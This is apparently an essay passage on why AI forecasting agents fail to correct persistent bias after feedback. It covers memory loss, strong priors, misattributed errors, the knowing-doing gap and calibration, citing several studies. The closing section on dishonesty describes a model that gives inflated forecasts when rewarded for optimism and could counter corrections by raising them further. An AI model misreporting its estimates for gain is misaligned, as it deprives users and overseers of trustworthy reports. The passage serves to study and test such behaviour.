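| The agent did not retain the feedback | It can't report past outcomes | Search its notes and prompt for the outcomes |
| It retained the feedback but did not consult it | It reports past outcomes when asked, but not when forecasting | Put the record directly before the next question |
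| A strong prior outweighed the feedback | Errors shrink slowly, especially on familiar subjects | Replace the names in the question with neutral labels |
| It put its errors down to chance | It expects its next error to average zero | Ask it to predict its next error |
| It applied the correction only to the same item | It gets repeated questions right, but new ones show the old bias | Repeat an old question, then ask a new one with the same cause |
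| It understood the bias but did not act on it | It predicts its next error correctly and doesn't change its forecast | State the size of the bias and ask for a corrected forecast |

With an AI system, the tester can save the agent's state after its last forecast and run each of these experiments on a separate copy, so that one experiment doesn't affect the next.

*Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) describes a method that suits the first two rows. The researchers gave AI assistants conversations that revealed 1,000 preferences and other facts about invented users, such as a pollen allergy. One test asked directly about the fact, and another set a task in which it mattered, such as planning a spring picnic. An assistant with a memory system called Mem0 passed the first test but failed the second in 722 cases. When the researchers repeated the second test on these cases, supplying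 the original conversation fixed 31% of them, and stating the fact outright fixed another 53%. The assistant still failed the remaining 16%.

In a forecasting test, the tester would first give the agent a list of its past forecasts and their outcomes, and then a summary of its errors, as in the comparison arms described earlier. If the list alone removes the persistent error, the agent had not been consulting its record.

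Lost feedback is worth ruling out first because it can be very common. In *What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), a language model with a limited memory answered 300 questions. The fact it needed was missing from the prompt 158 times, while it answered wrongly despite having the fact only 38 times. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) found that with better memory systems, agents more often failed to use the right record after it was retrieved, although missing records remained the most common failure.

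A strong prior should give way as evidence accumulates. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, measured how quickly this happens in five language models. In one task, the models predicted how far a beam bends from its depth and width. Depth matters much more, but some examples in the prompt came from a false formula that swapped their roles. The researchers scored predictions from +1, for following the true formula, to −1, for following the false one. Naming the inputs made the models give less weight to the false examples. Across 12 such tasks, when all five examples were false, the median score was −0.24 if the prompt named the inputs and −0.86 if it described them neutrally.

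With 20 examples, the influence of the names faded as the number of false examples rose, and in four of the five models the decline was consistent with Bayes' rule. On a scale from 0 to 1, the weight the models gave to prior knowledge ranged from 0.04 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.81 for Gemini 3 Flash. In the warehouse test, the tester could call the manager's report "number A" and the auditor's count "number B". If the bias then disappears, the agent's beliefs about managers or warehouses were probably responsible. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, also found that models' errors in predicting biased coins came mainly from poor priors, not from faulty updating.

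No published study appears to test directly whether models attribute their errors to chance. A simple test is to ask a model to predict its own errors, but the tester should also give a second model the same record and ask it to predict them. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) questions whether a model can predict its own correctness better than other models can. If the second model predicts the errors and the first doesn't, the record contained a detectable pattern that the first model missed.

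An agent may also blame the wrong cause. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an agent that tries to pay for a booking change with a travel certificate, which the rules forbid. After the payment fails, the agent might decide that it did the steps in the wrong order, save this as a lesson and try the certificate again. Deleting the notes can show whether they do harm. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) studied 16 simulated household tasks in which an agent using GPT-3.5 kept writing nearly the same note after each failure. None of its 121 notes mentioned the right object. When the researchers wiped the notes before every attempt, the agent solved two of the tasks on the first attempt, where it had previously needed seven and eight. It still failed the other 14 within ten attempts, and the researchers attribute those failures to a lack of ability.

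If a correction seems to work only on the same item, the agent may have failed to retain it. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) points out that some agents discard their reflections when a task ends, so a mistake they have just fixed can return in the next task. The tester should therefore ask the new question while the old correction is still in the prompt.

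The last cause in the table is called the knowing-doing gap. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) studied it in simple games and narrowed it with reinforcement learning. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) measures a moral version by asking a model to judge an action as an observer, then putting it in the same situation and recording what it does. In a forecasting version, the tester would ask the model what another forecaster with the same record should predict, then ask for its own forecast.

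Poor decisions after feedback don't always reveal such a gap. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models nine coding contracts in a row, each worth $1 for success and −$1 for failure. The researchers chose the contracts so that each model could complete about half of them, and the results of the contracts it accepted stayed in its prompt. Every model still overestimated its chances at the ninth contract, although some had become less overconfident. But the models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, so the fault lay in the estimates. (Nine contracts is also a short test. A model that starts at 80%, and gives that estimate as much weight as ten results, should still say 67% after four successes and four failures.)

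### A model that can describe its bias

Suppose a model forecasts the percentage of trains that will run on time on each of 20 railway lines, and sees the true figure after each forecast. Its forecasts are 8 points too high on average, and the errors have a standard deviation of 4 points. When the tester asks about its record, the model correctly replies that it has been overestimating by about 8 points, but its next forecasts are too high by just as much.

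The system is failing to use information in its past errors. A program that subtracted the average past error from the next forecast would reduce the expected squared error from 80 to about 17. The model's reply also suggests that it received the answers and could find the pattern in them. To confirm this, the tester should ask a copy that never saw the record the same question, because "I tend to be overconfident" is a safe guess for a language model. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), the models' average confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. In a similar check, Feng and colleagues found that models without the conversations answered fewer than 3% of the direct questions correctly.

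It is still unclear why the forecasts stayed the same. If the tester asked a separate copy of the model to describe the record, the copy that kept forecasting never saw that description. It may not have consulted its record. If so, putting the description before the next question should lower its forecast by about 8 points. If the description was already in the conversation, the tester can ask for a forecast and a predicted error together.

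| What the model says about its next error | Possible explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast is probably 8 points too high | It understands the bias but doesn't act on it | Ask for a first estimate, a correction and a final forecast as separate numbers |
| No error expected, because the earlier misses were bad luck | It puts its errors down to chance | Ask how often chance would produce such a record |
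| No error expected, because this is a well-run line | A strong prior outweighs the record | Hide the names of the lines |
| No error expected, because it has already subtracted 8 | It only claims to have corrected, or its first estimate has risen | Compare the forecast with that of a copy without the record |

These checks are necessary because a model's stated reason may not be the real one. In this example, bad luck would be a poor explanation, because if forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, at least 19 of 20 would be too high in only about one in 50,000 sequences.

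Telling a model the size of its bias is a better experiment than giving it a general warning. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked models for the probability that a plan would succeed and, separately, that it would fail. GPT-5.4's two answers added up to 110% on average. When they warned it that AI systems are often too optimistic, its average estimate fell by 3.6 points, which they count as about a third of the bias. The bias disappeared on other questions that stated the true rate, but there the models only had to repeat a number. Neither the warning nor the stated rate told the model how large its own bias was.

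Something like the railway case happened in Project Vend, in which an AI agent called Claudius ran a small shop at Anthropic. An employee questioned the 25% discount for Anthropic employees, since almost all the customers were employees. Claudius agreed and announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but Inc. reported that it was offering them again within days. Anthropic concluded that Claudius "did not reliably learn from these mistakes". The behavior alone doesn't show whether Claudius had lost its plan or still had it and didn't follow it, and better memory would help only in the first case.

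### When a track record is a reason for self-distrust

An agent's reasons for a forecast usually seem good to it, but they seemed just as good for its last 20 forecasts, which averaged 8 points too high. It can therefore treat its first estimate as evidence, like the reading of a thermometer that always reads 8 degrees too high. If the first estimate is 80%, the best forecast is near 72%, even if the agent can't tell which of its reasons is wrong.

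Correcting a new forecast for past errors works only if the new question resembles the old ones and the agent still forecasts in the same way. An agent that has stopped using a faulty source, for example, has reason to expect smaller errors. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' probabilities in a given domain were often consistently too high or too low, which makes them easy to correct. However, performance varied so much between tasks based on the same data that success on one was a poor guide to success on another.

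How much to correct also depends on the agent's prior. Suppose it starts out expecting no bias and gives that expectation as much weight as k past forecasts. After 20 forecasts that average 8 points too high, it should lower the next one by

8 × 20 / (20 + k) points.

If k is 4, the correction is 6.7 points. If k is 140, it is only 1 point.

Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson defend professional forecasters by arguing that a rational agent with a reasonable but wrong prior may err in the same direction for years. This defense is compatible with the duty to correct, because their Bayesian learner uses its record and always expects its next error to be zero. The defense therefore can't excuse an agent that expects its forecast to be 8 points too high and gives it anyway, whatever its prior. It might excuse an agent that corrects by only 1 point, if that agent based such a strong prior on good grounds,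 such as a record of 140 earlier, unbiased forecasts for the same railway, and not on a general feeling of confidence.

An agent is hard to judge when it expects no further error and its prior is defensible. A forecaster who has overestimated interest rates for five years may know this and still have no idea whether rates will keep falling. The past errors are then a reason to be less confident, but not necessarily to forecast lower rates.

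An agent that distrusts its forecasts must also decide whether to trust its own reading of the record. For this, a calculation is safer than a written diagnosis. When Dixit and colleagues had a program extract the failed steps from the log, instead of asking the agent what had gone wrong, the share of notes that mentioned the right object rose from 0% to 86%, but the agent still solved only three of the 16 tasks.

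### Whether norms of belief revision apply to language models

Calling persistent error irrational assumes that the agent is the kind of thing that can be irrational. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, distinguish irrational agents, which break norms that apply to them, from arational things such as toasters, to which the norms don't apply at all. They argue that norms for revising beliefs did not yet apply to the language models of the time:

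1. A state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness. There is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that you are a chef, but there is something wrong with falsely believing it.
2. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text are correct if they help to predict text, so they aren't beliefs. Further training for truthfulness can turn them into beliefs.
3. A model with beliefs ought to keep them consistent, since contradictory beliefs can't all be true.
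4. The Bayesian norm for changing beliefs requires a response to evidence. People get evidence by perceiving the world or communicating with others. Language models don't perceive, and it is unclear what would count as evidence for them, so this norm doesn't yet apply.

Hofweber and colleagues add that when developers retrain or edit a model, its beliefs may change, but the change comes from outside and is not the model's own rational response.

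The fourth step is open to question for an agent that receives resolution feedback. An agent that reads "the true figure was 72%" gets something much like communication, which Hofweber and colleagues accept as a source of evidence for people. Their examples of changing a model's beliefs are retraining and editing, not reading. They could reply that resembling human communication isn't enough, and that someone still has to explain what makes a sentence in a prompt evidence for the model.

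Even if their argument succeeds, the third step still applies to part of the railway case. A model that forecasts 80% and adds that this is probably 8 points too high has given two different best estimates of the same number. This inconsistency is a fault if the model has beliefs that ought to be consistent, whether or not any norm governs how it learns.

Judging a system only as a forecaster doesn't require deciding whether it has beliefs. Forecast efficiency relates forecasts to the information available when the forecaster made them, so it applies to anything that produces forecasts, including a committee or a weather model. *Martingale Score* similarly measures only the beliefs that a model's text expresses and leaves open whether models hold beliefs as people do. In the test of serial correlation, the forecaster is the whole system: the model, its notes, the software that searches them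 and any program that adjusts the final number. If this system had the answers to earlier questions and its forecasts kept the same avoidable bias, it forecast badly. That doesn't imply that it is irrational or to blame.

A system can also pass the test when the model inside it has not learned from feedback. *AIA Forecaster* examines statistical corrections that a program can apply to a model's forecasts. If such a program subtracted 8 points in the railway case, the system would pass even though the model had learned nothing. Testing the model itself requires looking at its forecasts before the correction.

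### What each verdict means for relying on the system

If the system failed to learn, its forecasts can still be useful if someone else keeps the record and corrects them. Users shouldn't expect more feedback of the same kind to remove the bias, and they shouldn't let the system work alone where nobody checks the outcomes. They also need a separate correction for each model and kind of task. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of completing computer tasks before starting. On one set of tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points and Qwen3.5-9B by 38, and overconfidence grew by 2 to 3 points on a harder set.

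If the system only lacks information, its past errors don't help to predict its next ones. In the railway example, it might have no information about planned strikes and repairs, and miss by 15 points in either direction. Subtracting its average error wouldn't help. It needs better sources, and until it has them, users can rely on it only for decisions that would still be sound if the forecast were off by 15 points.

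If the errors are due to bad luck, that is a reason to collect more forecasts without adjusting them. If the 20 forecasts had been probabilities for yes-or-no questions, an average error of 8 points would have been unremarkable, because its standard error would have been about 11 points. Having an 80% chance of detecting a bias of that size takes about 290 independent questions.

Showing that an agent is dishonest requires another kind of evidence, since a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes something else. Signs of hidden knowledge may not be enough, because a classifier may find information in a model that the model doesn't use when it answers. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a classifier that read the internal states of Qwen 2.5 7B ranked a dangerous medical case above a harmless one 98.2% of the time, while the model's own answers caught only 45.1%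 of the dangers. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first measures ranking and the second measures detection.

A better test is to change what the forecaster gains from its answer. Suppose the railway forecasts are 8 points too high when the model is rewarded for optimism, but unbiased when it is rewarded only for accuracy. This would show that the model can forecast accurately but doesn't always do so, although it wouldn't prove that the model intends to deceive. Such a system is harder to rely on than one that fails to learn, because subtracting 8 points corrects a constant bias, but a system that gains from high forecasts could respond to the correction by raising them another 8 points.
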